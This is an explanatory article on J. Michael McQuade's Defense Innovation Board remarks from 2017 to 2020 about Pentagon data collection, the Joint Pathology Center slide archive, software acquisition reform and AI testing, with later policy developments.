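# J. Michael McQuade's public remarks on Pentagon software, data and AI

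## Who is Michael McQuade, and where did he speak about Pentagon technology?

J. Michael McQuade is a physicist and former aerospace executive who now directs a technology policy program at Harvard University's Kennedy School. He was a founding member of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders that advises the US Secretary of Defense on technology and working practices, and was still a member in September 2020. At the board's public meetings, he spoke about why the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the current administration also calls the Department of War) struggles to put modern software and artificial intelligence (AI) into use. He talked mainly about the data the Pentagon failed to keep, how slowly it buys software, and how hard it is to test AI systems.

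All of McQuade's known remarks on the Pentagon date from April 2017 to September 2020. Most survive only in a note-taker's paraphrase, so any single phrase is limited evidence of what he said.

### Career

McQuade earned his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees at Carnegie Mellon University. His doctorate was in experimental high-energy physics, for research on charm quarks at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory. He worked in medical technology as well as aerospace. The Belfer Center's profile *J. Michael McQuade* lists him as a former president of Eastman Kodak's Health Imaging business and a former head of 3M's medical products division. The board's recommendation on a military pathology archive, which he later presented, was closer to his medical work than to his aerospace work.

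His standing on defense matters comes mostly from his next job, as senior vice president for science and technology at United Technologies Corporation. He held it from 2006 to 2018, according to *J. Michael McQuade*, a biography on a University of Connecticut site. He oversaw research, engineering and development across the company's business units, which served the aerospace, defense, building and energy industries. He would therefore have had a seller's knowledge of acquisition, the rules and offices through which the Pentagon specifies, funds, buys and tests what it uses.

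In August 2018 Carnegie Mellon announced that McQuade, already a trustee, would become its vice president for research, a new post reporting directly to the president (*Michael McQuade Named Vice President for Research*, 2018). He started in January 2019, according to *Personal Mention* (2018) in the campus newsletter, The Piper. In May 2021 the university told staff that he would retire at the end of the academic year. The notice, *Retirement of Dr. J. Michael McQuade* (2021), describes a "three-year tenure", though the dates add up to about two and a half years. He then served as special advisor to the university's president.

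Part of McQuade's work at Carnegie Mellon was to build alliances with federal agencies, including the Department of Defense, according to Gerson (2019) in *McQuade Brings Capital Perspectives to CMU*. He was therefore advising the Pentagon while part of his paid job was to bring his university closer to it. His diagnosis could still be right, but he gave it as a member of the community that supplies the Pentagon with technology and research.

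McQuade has directed the Program on Emerging Technology, Scientific Advancement, and Global Policy since September 2024, when the Belfer Center, the Kennedy School's center for science and international affairs, launched it (Belfer Center, 2024). He still held the post in April 2026, according to his biography in the agenda for the center's *2026 Spring Gathering* (2026).

### The Defense Innovation Board

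Ash Carter, then Secretary of Defense, set up the board in 2016, and Eric Schmidt of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, led it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time that the board's job was to find the best current practices in innovation for the Pentagon to copy. Carter planned for twelve members and wanted people who could think outside "our five-sided box".

The membership leaned toward Silicon Valley and the universities. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017) for January 9 list ten voting members, including Schmidt, McQuade, the biologist Eric Lander, the Facebook executive Marne Levine, the retired admiral William McRaven, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, and Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the civic-technology group Code for America. McQuade was the only one of the ten from a big aerospace manufacturer. Later members brought more experience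 with military hardware. Missy Cummings had flown Navy fighters before running a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, and Mark Sirangelo had headed space systems at Sierra Nevada Corporation.

McQuade co-chaired the Science and Technology subcommittee with Richard Murray, a professor of control systems and bioengineering at the California Institute of Technology. The two often spoke in turn on the same item, so distinguishing their views takes some care. A second subcommittee handled workforce and culture.

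Members of the Defense Innovation Board were unpaid. "We work for free", Schmidt told an audience in Austin, according to the transcript in the board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020) for March 5. He also explained that the board had to hold public meetings because it was a federal advisory committee, which is why anyone can read what it discussed. The board announced the Austin meeting in advance, streamed it live and took public comments. Commenters had two minutes each, and the rules barred members from answering.

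Board members visited military commands and offices before making any recommendations. At the July 2017 meeting, Schmidt listed fourteen they had visited, including the National Security Agency, Naval Special Warfare Command and the Pentagon comptroller's office. The Science and Technology subcommittee had also made two trips that year, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017) for July 12. On one, it visited the Air Force Research Laboratory and Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, because it wanted to compare the Defense Department with the Department of Energy, which owns Sandia. On the other, it visited US Cyber Command and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks. McQuade's early remarks rest largely on what he and his colleagues saw and heard on visits like these, and much less on measurement.

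A subcommittee then drafted a recommendation and brought it to a public meeting. The recommendation on data followed the usual course. The board introduced it in January 2017 and discussed it in April with guest speakers from the armed services and Pentagon offices. The subcommittee rewrote it in response, and the full board passed it unanimously in July. Some proposals stalled. In January 2018, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2018), Schmidt took up four proposals and the board approved two. The sponsors of the other two, one of which McQuade had helped to develop, asked for more time.

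Proposals that reached a vote tended to pass without dissent. The Defense Innovation Board unanimously approved six recommendations on one morning in October 2019, according to its *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019). Because a sponsor could hold a proposal back until it was ready, unanimity is weak evidence that anyone had examined the proposals closely.

None of this was binding on the Pentagon. Brookings, in *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*, called the board's 2019 recommendations on AI ethics non-binding but expected the department to adopt many of them. *Software Is Never Done*, the 2019 study that McQuade and Murray led, opens with a notice that its opinions do not necessarily represent the department's official position.

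On April 4, 2017, the board's executive director, Joshua Marcuse, reported that Carter had accepted only three of the first eleven recommendations. Carter's successor was reviewing all of them afresh, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017). One of the three called for a chief innovation officer, and Marcuse warned that a reorganization ordered by Congress would affect it. Another called for a center for AI and machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples). The Pentagon later created a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Schmidt claimed "a little bit of a role" in it, according to CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*.

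Congress also sought the board's advice. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2018, it ordered the study of how the Pentagon buys and builds software, and in the fiscal 2020 act it asked the board to assess progress. Schmidt joked in Austin that the members had planned to write no reports, "because we figured nobody would read them", but then the government began to demand them.

### What he said, and where

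The evidence for March 2019 comes from outside the minutes. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that McQuade and Murray briefly introduced the draft of their software study. An official photo caption in *Defense Innovation Board Meets in Quarterly Meeting* (Ferdinando, 2019) confirms that McQuade spoke. Two defense news outlets, C4ISRNET and Breaking Defense, each quoted a sentence of his from October 2019. The last known occasion is an online meeting in September 2020, covered in the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020).

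| Date and place | Subject | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|
| April 4, 2017, the Pentagon | Why the department should collect and keep its data | Minutes, paraphrased |
| July 12, 2017, Mountain View, California | The board's recommendation on data, before the vote | Minutes, paraphrased |
| January 17, 2018, Arlington, Virginia | Managing technology projects by deadline; the new software study | Minutes, paraphrased |
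| March 21, 2019, National Defense University, Washington | Draft of the software study, with Murray | FedScoop report; Ferdinando caption |
| October 31, 2019, Georgetown University, Washington | Ethics principles for military AI; preparing the armed forces for AI | Very brief minutes; quotations in C4ISRNET and Breaking Defense |
| March 5, 2020, Austin, Texas | A military pathology archive; coming projects | Minutes and verbatim transcript |
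| September 15, 2020, online | Testing AI systems | Minutes, paraphrased |

The list is almost certainly incomplete, since it includes only seven public sessions and the board counted its September 2020 session as its sixteenth. McQuade also attended in January 2017 and July 2019. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) for July 10 list him among the members present.

### How far to trust the wording

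In 2017 and 2018 the minute-takers recorded McQuade's remarks in the third person ("Dr. McQuade said that..."). Some lines sound like speech and may well be his own words, such as the July 2017 remark that the department is "nothing if not data rich". But the minutes don't put these lines in quotation marks, so nobody can now tell his phrasing from the note-taker's.

The minutes also contain small errors. They list the same recommendation on machine learning as number 5 in April 2017 and number 4 in July, and it is impossible to tell whether McQuade or the note-taker got it wrong. They also list both the July 2017 and January 2018 sessions as the board's fourth, although the board had also met in October 2017. The minutes therefore seem more reliable for the general line of an argument than for figures and exact terms.

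The October 2019 minutes are the least detailed, even though the board voted on AI ethics that day. Several sentences are in the future tense ("Richard Murray will acknowledge..."), so staff seem to have adapted the minutes from a running order drafted before the meeting. The minutes list McQuade among the members who debated an "off switch" for AI systems but don't record what any of them argued. They also list a transcript as an attachment, but the attachment contains only a heading.

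Press reports fill a little of the gap for that day. C4ISRNET quotes one sentence of McQuade's from the public discussion, and Breaking Defense quotes one from a press conference. Neither includes the question that prompted the remark or any qualification that followed.

The March 2020 Austin transcript is far better evidence of what speakers said, because it preserves false starts and mistakes, but it doesn't show whether they were right. Schmidt, for example, introduces McQuade as "President for Research at Carnegie Mellon University", leaving out the word "Vice", an error that a paraphrase might have silently corrected.

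*Software Is Never Done* needs to be treated separately from McQuade's own remarks. His name comes first on the cover, but Murray, Pahlka, Gilman Louie, Milo Medin and Trae' Stephens also signed it. The report shows what he was willing to sign, but not which sentences he wrote or which he would have put differently on his own.

### After 2020

There is no known later interview, testimony or panel appearance in which McQuade discusses the Pentagon. Newer remarks on Pentagon AI often turn out to be from Emil Michael, a different person. Michael was Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering when he spoke on the panel recorded in the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025).

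The gap matters because AI changed so much after 2020. McQuade's Pentagon remarks date from a time when the military typically used AI to sort images, and they don't cover chatbots or AI agents. In April 2017 he suggested that the board concentrate on surveillance footage, where computer vision had recently improved and could do some of the human analysts' work.

McQuade also discussed language models, the systems behind chatbots, in *A Conversation with Michael McQuade*, an undated Belfer Center interview for the launch of his Harvard program. He would welcome a rule requiring every model to meet a minimum safety standard, but he sees a technical obstacle. Testers can judge whether a model's answer is right, but he said it was not yet clear whether anyone could establish with confidence how the model had arrived at it. He added that methods of "test and evaluation", the Pentagon's term for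 checking that a system works, "are not moving fast enough". He wanted to know what developers would have to build into such systems to make them verifiable in new ways without holding back innovation.

Most of the interview is about the program itself. McQuade hoped to train policymakers who understand technology and technologists who understand policy. He thought this was urgent because the technologies were advancing faster than the institutions meant to govern them, and because the United States was no longer the sole scientific leader. The edited text may contain an error. McQuade appears to say that emerging technologies now draw strong "public sector" investment, but his contrast with a few decades ago, when early funding came mainly from government, makes sense only if he said or meant "private sector".

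He is describing a general problem of regulation here, and he mentions the Pentagon only when crediting Carter, its former head, with tying technology to policy at the Belfer Center. Still, these are his only known remarks in which he applies his concern about testing to the kind of AI now in wide use.

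## Why did he say military AI depends on data the Pentagon was not keeping?

Machine learning needs past examples, and the Pentagon can't go back and record the ones it chose not to keep. This was McQuade's main argument on April 4, 2017, when the board debated its twelfth recommendation, on data. He told the audience that the board's earlier recommendation on AI would work only if the technology had data to learn from.

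### The argument of April 2017

According to the Defense Innovation Board's minutes, McQuade said that computation, bandwidth and storage had become abundant, and that data had become, in some ways, the most valuable strategic asset of the century. He said the value of data can rise or fall over time, and nobody knows which it will do when deciding whether to collect it. If the department doesn't collect the data, it can't use it later. Without data, trying to build machine-learning systems that help soldiers or keep the department ahead of its adversaries becomes "an exercise in futility", in the minute-taker's wording. He concluded that the department should start from the assumption that it will collect all military data, store it and make it available for future use.

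Keeping a useless record wastes a little storage, but nobody can recover a useful record that the department never made. As storage gets cheaper, it makes sense to keep records that are less likely to matter. But staff also have to label and protect what they keep, and a large store of military records could do great damage in the wrong hands. McQuade acknowledged concerns about privacy, security and intellectual property, but the minutes don't record him giving a rule for when these should outweigh the default of keeping data.

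Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, from the Pentagon's intelligence office, said the Air Force's surveillance systems collected 22 terabytes a day, or about 8 petabytes (8 million gigabytes) a year, and analysts couldn't keep up. Schmidt answered that a private company with modern computing wouldn't find 22 terabytes overwhelming. This supports McQuade's premise about cheap storage, but Shanahan was describing a different problem, since the Air Force had kept this data and still couldn't make full use of it.

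### Objections in the room

Lieutenant General Ed Cardon, who worked on reforming the Army's business practices, said that data collection must answer a question that helps commanders in the field. This is close to the opposite of McQuade's default, but Cardon's example fits either view. The Army had discovered that a three-year-old problem with one of its platforms came down to a $100 part, and Cardon blamed the lack of data in its routine processes. Presumably nobody had known three years earlier to ask about that part. Neil deGrasse Tyson said that asking the right questions had mattered most in his field, astrophysics, so he wanted a strategy for querying the data as well as collecting it. But he later added that the data may hold the answer to a question that nobody on the ground has asked yet.

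Bess Dopkeen, from the Pentagon's cost-assessment office, disputed the assumption that the department had plenty of data and lacked only the software and people to analyze it. She said that in acquisition, the only area she spoke for, nobody had ever collected the data strategically. Offices competed for money and for their leaders' trust, so those that owned data gained by limiting access to it. They also feared that sharing it would expose problems or invite oversight. In her experience, people could get data only through personal relationships.

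Brigadier General B. Chance Saltzman, from the Air Force's operations staff, disagreed. He said the data was available, but the department didn't pull it together quickly enough for it to be useful in operations. He wanted it in one place, with a policy that gave everyone access.

Both could be right, since Dopkeen was describing purchasing and Saltzman was describing operations. Fixing Saltzman's problem would mostly take technical integration and clear rules, while fixing Dopkeen's would take changing what people gain and lose by sharing data, which cheap storage does not do. A public commenter who had spent years working with federal procurement data supported her point about data quality, saying that records were often missing 80 to 90 percent of their fields.

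McQuade drew out the most damaging example when he asked William McRaven, the retired admiral on the board, how he would put a big-data strategy into practice, given how the system really works. McRaven said that people would first have to believe the data was valuable to those doing the fighting. He recalled that analysts in Iraq and Afghanistan had used software that was supposed to predict where the next roadside bomb would go off, and that it never worked, but talking to village elders did. The minutes don't record why the software failed, so it's hard to tell whether more data would have helped or the attacks were too hard to predict.

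McQuade then posed a hypothetical in which big data did nothing directly for the fighting force but made the department's "back office", its costs and logistics, 10 to 15 percent more efficient. McRaven agreed that this would still be very beneficial, and added that logistics would be decisive in stopping a North Korean advance. The minutes include no basis for the 10 to 15 percent figure, and McQuade seems to have been testing how far McRaven's objection went rather than making a forecast.

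He ended by suggesting that the recommendation would be stronger if it focused on the area with the most initial value, and he picked surveillance imagery. Earlier in the session, Shanahan had made a similar proposal to start with video from the small drones used in counterterrorism and deliver something usable within six months to a year. Choosing imagery was a partial concession to Cardon and McRaven. The department would still keep all its data, but it would begin its analysis where it already had a question to answer and a user.

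Eric Lander raised the security objection, asking how the department, if it solved its data problem, would keep an adversary from finding all its key insights in a "one-stop shop". Milo Medin, another board member, replied that scattered data is more vulnerable than consolidated data. A consolidated system can control access, log every use, encrypt the data and split it across several locations. Lander agreed, saying that most individual laboratories and medical centers have very limited security compared with cloud providers. Walter Isaacson cautioned that moving data to the cloud doesn't make it safe without those precautions. Medin's reply is convincing on how likely a break-in is, but less so on how much an intruder could take, which was the point of Lander's question. Schmidt eased the worry somewhat by saying that the plan was to reduce thousands of data centers to hundreds, not to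 one.

### The recommendation of July 2017

The rewritten text, now titled "Forge New Approach to Data Collection, Sharing, and Analysis", defined the problem more clearly and compared the Pentagon's habits with those of innovative companies. When McQuade introduced this version, he called the department "data rich". According to the Defense Innovation Board's July minutes, the only question was whether the data was properly available, curated and protected, and whether the department recognized it as a source of future military advantage.

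In April he had warned mainly about data the department never collected, but in July he was closer to Saltzman's view that the data existed and people couldn't use it. Medin returned to the problem of collection, saying that whenever a fighter plane or destroyer comes home and its data isn't collected, the department permanently loses training data, the examples a machine-learning system learns from. Both complaints can be true, since an organization can have plenty of some records and lack others, but "data rich" on its own understates what Dopkeen had told the board three months earlier.

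McQuade described a virtual construct that would make data available to people with the correct authorization, wherever it was physically stored, rather than putting all of the department's data on a single machine "in a vault". Schmidt asked whether this required a cloud service or whether there was something in between, and McQuade thought the answer was both. A large, coherent structure would eventually need the cloud, but many units could gather and search data locally in the meantime. He then repeated his main point from April as a matter of culture. The department had to stop insisting that data have a purpose and accept that it might not learn the purpose until later.

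Schmidt went further and said the department should store every piece of data somewhere, whatever its structure, because people could always discover the structure afterward. Marne Levine had drawn a different lesson from Facebook and Instagram in April. She advised putting data into a standard form at the start, because doing it later takes so much time that it becomes a barrier. Adam Grant, an organizational psychologist who had joined the board, said organizations that become data-driven tend to favor what is easy to measure and lose qualitative observations. Richard Murray agreed, and gave the example of Special Forces troops whose paper notes on local people get filed away when a new team rotates in. He thought handwriting recognition could recover such notes. The board voted unanimously soon after.

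### The pathology archive

In March 2020 McQuade described to the board a case in which the military had kept everything. The Joint Pathology Center in Maryland, part of the Defense Health Agency, holds about 55 million glass slides of human tissue, 31 million tissue blocks embedded in paraffin and more than 500,000 wet samples, collected over more than a century. He told the board that the slides were hard to share, hard to analyze and slowly degrading. He wanted the center to scan all the slides and link the images to patients' medical records, so that researchers could use them to train AI.

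The archive is good evidence for his claim that nobody can know the future value of data. Researchers used autopsy material from the 1918 influenza pandemic to sequence the virus about eighty years later, with methods that nobody in 1918 could have planned for. Paxton (2025), in *Joint pathology center collection poised to play big role in medical AI*, reports that the archive narrowly survived. The center's director, Mark Lyman, said there was "even some discussion about throwing the repository away" when the Pentagon closed the institute that held it. But the archive is a hand-picked example, remembered because it proved useful, and it doesn't show how much other material the military stored for a century without benefit.

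The board planned to start with a pilot and improve the process along the way. The center would scan 1 to 2 million slides in 12 months for $10 million to $15 million, then double its output in the second year. McQuade suggested a later target of "below $2 a slide, maybe it's a whole lot smaller than that". Lander, who had toured the warehouse, thought the cost could fall well below a dollar. The Defense Innovation Board's transcript gives no total for the whole archive.

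| Price per slide | Where the price comes from | Cost of 55 million slides |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | Pilot: $15 million for 1 million slides | $825 million |
| $10 | Pilot: $10 million for 1 million slides | $550 million |
| $7.50 | Pilot: $15 million for 2 million slides | $412.5 million |
| $5 | Pilot: $10 million for 2 million slides | $275 million |
| $2 | Upper limit of the later target | $110 million |
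| $1 | Upper limit of Lander's hope | $55 million |

The totals are correct only if the price covers the same work throughout, which is doubtful. Older slides need more cleaning and repair, and storing the images costs extra.

Storage may have been less of a problem than the board thought. McQuade spoke of "exabytes of data", and *Joint Pathology Center (JPC) Repository Enhancement* (Lander, 2020), the written version of the proposal, to which he contributed, also put the archive on that scale. But the paper gives a typical image size of 1 to 2 gigabytes. At that size, 55 million images would take up 55 to 110 petabytes, or roughly a tenth of an exabyte at most.

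When Schmidt asked who could possibly oppose the idea, McQuade said the issues were whether the center had the technology and could work at that scale. "There's a minor issue of money," he added. Schmidt worried that the center would scan only a subset of the slides because of cost and the usual difficulties. Lander and Mark Sirangelo replied that picking the most valuable slides might take more work than scanning them all. The board approved the proposal unanimously.

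### What became of the scanning

The center scaled up its scanning, but far more slowly than the board wanted. It asked companies for information in August 2020 and chose Johns Hopkins to help with the scanning in 2021. In late summer 2022 its leaders told congressional staff that they had scanned a million slides, according to ProPublica, which investigated the project that December. Money was a bigger obstacle than McQuade had suggested. ProPublica put the cost of a properly funded project at a few hundred million dollars, a tiny fraction of the defense budget, but the center had never received funding for the full job.

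In December 2024, the Defense Health Agency's *Joint Pathology Center Advances Collaborative Medical Research to Improve Patient Care* (2024) projected more than 1.6 million slides for that year. Paxton reported 1.5 million a year in September 2025. At that rate, 55 million slides would take about 37 years. Finishing within a decade, as the board proposed, would require 5.5 million a year. Lander's paper had warned against letting the work level off at 2 million a year, and the work seems to have leveled off below that. The program for a March 2026 military medicine conference, AMSUS's *From the AFIP to Age of AI* (2026), lists a session on the "blockers, challenges & limitations" still holding the project back.

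The most advanced results so far have come from small collections that experts prepared by hand. For the center's prostate cancer algorithms, one pathologist examined more than 2,000 specimens and circled the cancer in each. Another has curated over 20,000 soft-tissue cases, updating old diagnoses and adding patient details. Paxton found that the prostate algorithms were not yet in clinical use in September 2025, although Lyman expected them to be ready within 12 to 18 months. These experts could only work on specimens that somebody had saved, but saving specimens was easier than curating them. The archive therefore supports McQuade's July remarks about curation at least as well as his April case for keeping everything.

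### The dispute over Google's access

Google had wanted the collection long before the board took it up. According to ProPublica, Google made an unsolicited offer in December 2015 to scan the slides at its own expense. In return, it sought "exclusive access" to the data for at least four years and the right to charge the government for storing and using the digital copies. Clayton Simon, then the center's director, feared that Google was asking for enough personal detail to identify patients. The center broke off the talks in 2017.

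The board's 2020 proposal was at odds with such a deal. Lander's paper called for the Pentagon to own the data, free access for nonprofit researchers, and commercial terms start-ups could afford. But nobody in the public debate mentioned Google's earlier bid, even when Schmidt asked about opposition. Schmidt had run Google, though ProPublica's account doesn't connect him to the bid.

Google tried again to join the pilot and lost. In August 2021 it complained to Pentagon leaders that the center had unfairly excluded it, and it then lobbied Congress. In 2022 the House Armed Services Committee criticized the speed of the scanning and suggested that the center work with a microscope system that used Google software. At least a dozen Defense Department staff raised ethical or legal concerns about Google's efforts or its supporters in the military. Google told ProPublica that it had wanted exclusivity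 only in the early stages, to check the quality of the data, and that it aimed to save the slides before they deteriorated.

Consent is a harder problem for McQuade's default. Most of the samples came from patients whose doctors had sent a biopsy for a second opinion, and ProPublica found that few of those patients had signed forms agreeing to research. McQuade told the board that the center had to remove patients' identities while keeping the links to their medical records, but those aims conflict because a more detailed record is both more useful for training and easier to trace to a person. People who collect data without knowing its future purpose also can't ask patients to agree to that purpose.

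### Pentagon data sharing in 2025 and 2026

Official policy has moved toward the shared, virtual structure that McQuade described, although there is no evidence that his remarks caused this. In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued five "data decrees" directing offices to share data as widely as possible and to list their data in a federated catalog, a common index to data that stays in separate systems. Her memo also authorized the department's chief data officer to lead and issue guidance on data, according to GovCon Wire's *Kathleen Hicks Unveils Plans to Make DOD a Data Centric Organization* (2021).

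Nearly five years later, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, was still ordering offices to produce the catalogs. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, he gave them 30 days to deliver up-to-date versions to the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). He also authorized the CDAO to direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose. Anyone who refuses a CDAO request must justify the refusal within seven days to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can fix the problem or take it to the deputy secretary.

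The seven-day rule directly addresses the hoarding that Dopkeen described in 2017, because refusing to share data is now more trouble. It doesn't address McQuade's first complaint, because the strategy's public text is about opening up data the department already has and does not order it to collect or keep more.

The chief data officer's job has also shifted toward delivering AI. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave the post to Gavin Kliger, a software engineer who had worked on the administration's cost-cutting program and helped launch GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models. His duties include overseeing AI projects across the department and working with the leading AI companies, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon names former DOGE employee Gavin Kliger as new chief data officer*. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF Data Strategy*, released in April, still listed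 the Pentagon's new data strategy as "pending".

The main shared platform, Advana, gives users data from more than 400 business systems, according to the CDAO's *Analytic Tools* page. Defense One (2025) reported in August that the CDAO had paused Advana's development and planned to split it in two, one part for urgent and often classified military needs and one for business records. The Department of War's January memo, *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), instead divided the program into three. One, the War Data Platform, is meant to give AI agents and other software standardized access to the department's data.

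In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes of the CDAO explained the change. He said Advana had gathered many users and tools, some of which didn't serve the whole department, and his office now wanted to focus on modernizing the underlying data layer. Accenture Federal Services won the main contract to integrate the new platform. DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026) reported that by August 2026, people familiar with the deal were uneasy about how the government had handled it.

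## Why did he think the Pentagon was slow at software, and what would he change?

McQuade's basic explanation was that software differs in kind from hardware, and that the Pentagon was buying both in much the same way. He made the first point on January 17, 2018, when he introduced the study that Congress had just ordered. According to the Defense Innovation Board's minutes, he said that software's nature makes acquiring it inherently different, and that cyber threats are very unlike threats to hardware. He also said the board was assuming that no single solution would suit all of the Pentagon's software. The second point comes mainly from the finished study, which he signed with five others.

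### Managing by time

He made his most specific proposal earlier in the same meeting, while the board was discussing a draft "fast track" for technology projects. He said the crucial element was to manage programs by time instead of by cost or milestones. By the end of a set period, a program would have to produce an effective minimum viable product, the simplest version that does a useful job for real users.

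Suppose an air base wants software to track aircraft repairs. An office that manages by milestones might spend two years listing every feature and then pay a contractor to design, write and test the software in turn. The project could pass every review on budget while the mechanics had nothing to use until the fourth year. An office that manages by time would set a date six months away and cut features until the team could meet it. The first version might only show one squadron which aircraft are waiting for which parts, but the mechanics could try it, and the office would find out after six months if it was no good.

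Two speakers at the meeting partly supported him. Sharon Woods, from the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon team that brings in private-sector methods, said its projects could produce a deployable first version in as little as six months. She said many program officers were more comfortable hearing that a project would take two to three years and cost tens of millions of dollars. Schmidt recalled that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had once given developers a year to build a project and a second year to get it ready to hand over, and had canceled the project if they failed.

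A team can meet a deadline by delivering something trivial or badly tested. McQuade did say the product had to be "effective", but the minutes don't record who would judge that. Deadlines are also riskier where software controls a weapon. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives the example of the THAAD missile defense system. After years of failed tests, its manufacturer told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The Pentagon had signed the contract in 1992 and didn't field the system until 2008.

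McQuade himself worried that the fast track might duplicate existing efforts. Many organizations, he said, had set up some kind of rapid capabilities office over several decades. The board also had to balance developers' freedom to experiment against the formal procedure that any such office would bring. He raised a similar concern that day about a plan to support inventive people in the ranks, whom he wanted to encourage without making the process too formal.

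### The software study

McQuade told the board that the study would take a year, collect examples of the best and worst practice, and recommend changes to the law as well as changes that didn't require legislation. Murray said they wanted to avoid "yet another acquisition study". The work took about eighteen months, and the team released short guides for comment along the way.

In *Defense Innovation Board Do's and Don'ts for Software*, McQuade, Medin and Murray (2018) compared the Pentagon's observed practices with the ones they wanted, and listed the laws, regulations and policies standing in the way. The guide has only three authors, so it is probably closer to McQuade's own views than the final report is, though it doesn't show which lines were his.

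The final report's main theme is that speed and cycle time, the time between working releases, are the most important measures for managing software. McQuade and his colleagues described a "waterfall" process in which offices spend years writing requirements and choosing contractors, so users' needs and enemy tactics have often changed by the time the software arrives. They argued that working faster also lowers risk, because users find faults earlier.

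Another theme is that software depends on skilled people. The six authors cited Steve Jobs, who said that the best developer could be 50 or even 100 times better than an average one. Jobs was giving his opinion in a 1995 interview, not measuring it, and the case for hiring good engineers doesn't need a ratio that high.

The remaining theme repeats McQuade's point from January 2018 that software is not hardware and not all software is the same. The paper distinguishes off-the-shelf office software from, for example, the code that controls a jet engine, which it acknowledges needs extensive analysis and testing before anyone flies with it.

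They made ten main recommendations, paraphrased below, and sixteen further ones.

| Recommendation | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Create separate acquisition routes for software | Rules designed for hardware cause delay |
| Fund software through a single budget category | Development, production and upkeep draw on separate money |
| Build shared digital infrastructure in each service | Every program builds its own tools |
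| Automate testing | Testing comes at the end and holds up release |
| Share security approvals | Programs repeat checks on the same components |
| Set up software units in each service | Technical staff lack support and visibility |
| Train senior officials and program managers | They learned their methods on hardware |
| Require access to source code written for the Pentagon | The department often can't inspect or rebuild its own systems |
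| Build security into the whole system | An intruder who gets past the perimeter can reach too much |
| Replace rigid requirements with a ranked list of features | Programs spend years writing requirements |

### How the main changes would work

The separate acquisition route was meant to make frequent releases normal. The Pentagon would ask Congress to approve routes for at least two classes of software, such as applications and embedded code, and try those routes on a first group of programs. Officials would then turn what they learned into permanent rules. Automated data on each program would replace much of the manual reporting, which, according to the paper, was often out of date by the time anyone discussed it.

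The budget change addresses a more technical obstacle, which is that the Pentagon funds research and development, production, and upkeep separately. A software team may fix a security hole, improve an old feature and add a new one in the same week. With a single budget line, the team could do whatever users needed most without first checking which kind of money it had. At the January 2018 meeting, Air Force colonel Chad Hartman told the board that newer ways of developing software didn't fit traditional research funding, and that some projects had progressed partly by working in a "gray space". The disadvantage of a single line is that Congress uses the separate categories to control spending, so McQuade and colleagues drafted replacement budget forms and legislative language.

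Automated testing would move checks from the end of a project into everyday development. Each time programmers changed the code, software would test it for errors and security flaws, and users would try working versions throughout. Without this, frequent releases would either be unsafe or have to wait for testers.

Security approvals cause another delay. An official must grant an "authorization to operate" before a system can run on a military network, and programs rarely accept authorizations granted to other programs. The study proposed that once the department had approved a component, other programs could use it where appropriate. This would save repeated work, but a flaw that the first reviewer missed could spread to every program that relied on the approval.

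These changes depend on one another, as Murray told the board in March 2019. A new acquisition route wouldn't achieve much if its programs still had to wait for the right kind of funding or a new security approval.

McQuade's recorded remarks at the study's presentations are brief. FedScoop's *Defense Innovation Board introduces software acquisition study* reported his announcement in March that the internal team behind the study had funding to stay on and help carry it out. The funding mattered because earlier panels had tended to publish their findings and leave implementation to others. Neil deGrasse Tyson told the same meeting that he couldn't imagine a rational objection to the report, and the board approved it unanimously.

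In May, McQuade told reporters, "Never use lines of code to manage a program." He was responding to the F-35 fighter program's habit of boasting about its roughly 10 million lines, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DIB Calls for Revamped View of Software Development, Acquisition* (2019). He said counting lines encourages the Pentagon to pay contractors by the line, which could fill a product with unnecessary code. He wanted programs judged on speed and cycle time. His objection is sound, since good engineers often improve software by shortening it. But contractors can also game release counts by shipping many small updates that nobody needs.

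### Technical staff and commercial software

In January 2018 the board approved a new career field for service members with skills in innovation, science and engineering. Marne Levine, who presented it, said such people often felt underused or left for private companies because they couldn't advance while staying technical. McQuade clarified that the proposal was aimed at people in uniform who wanted to stay in technical roles, not at civilians or contractors. Schmidt suggested looking at civilians separately.

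In the software study, McQuade and colleagues proposed units of military and civilian programmers in each service, with their own career track like those for military doctors, lawyers and musicians. They advised recruiters to assume that a talented engineer would stay two to four years. They also argued that the Pentagon needs its own programmers even when contractors write the code, because otherwise nobody in the government can tell when a contractor is going wrong. But they listed promotion among the problems they couldn't solve, since it depends more on time in grade than on ability.

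The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation is still asking for much the same thing. Its paper *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* proposes a dedicated AI career track for uniformed and civilian staff. Another of its papers, *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent*, describes an imagined graduate who takes a $145,000 industry job instead of a $55,000 Pentagon data science post after hearing nothing from the government for more than five weeks. A career track would not fix the pay gap or the wait in that example.

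The study's rule for commercial software was that the Pentagon should not build what it can buy. If a product meets 80 percent of a need, the department should buy it and adjust either the product or the requirement. The stricter advice for ordinary business systems, such as accounting, was to nearly always leave the software alone and change the Pentagon's own procedures to fit.

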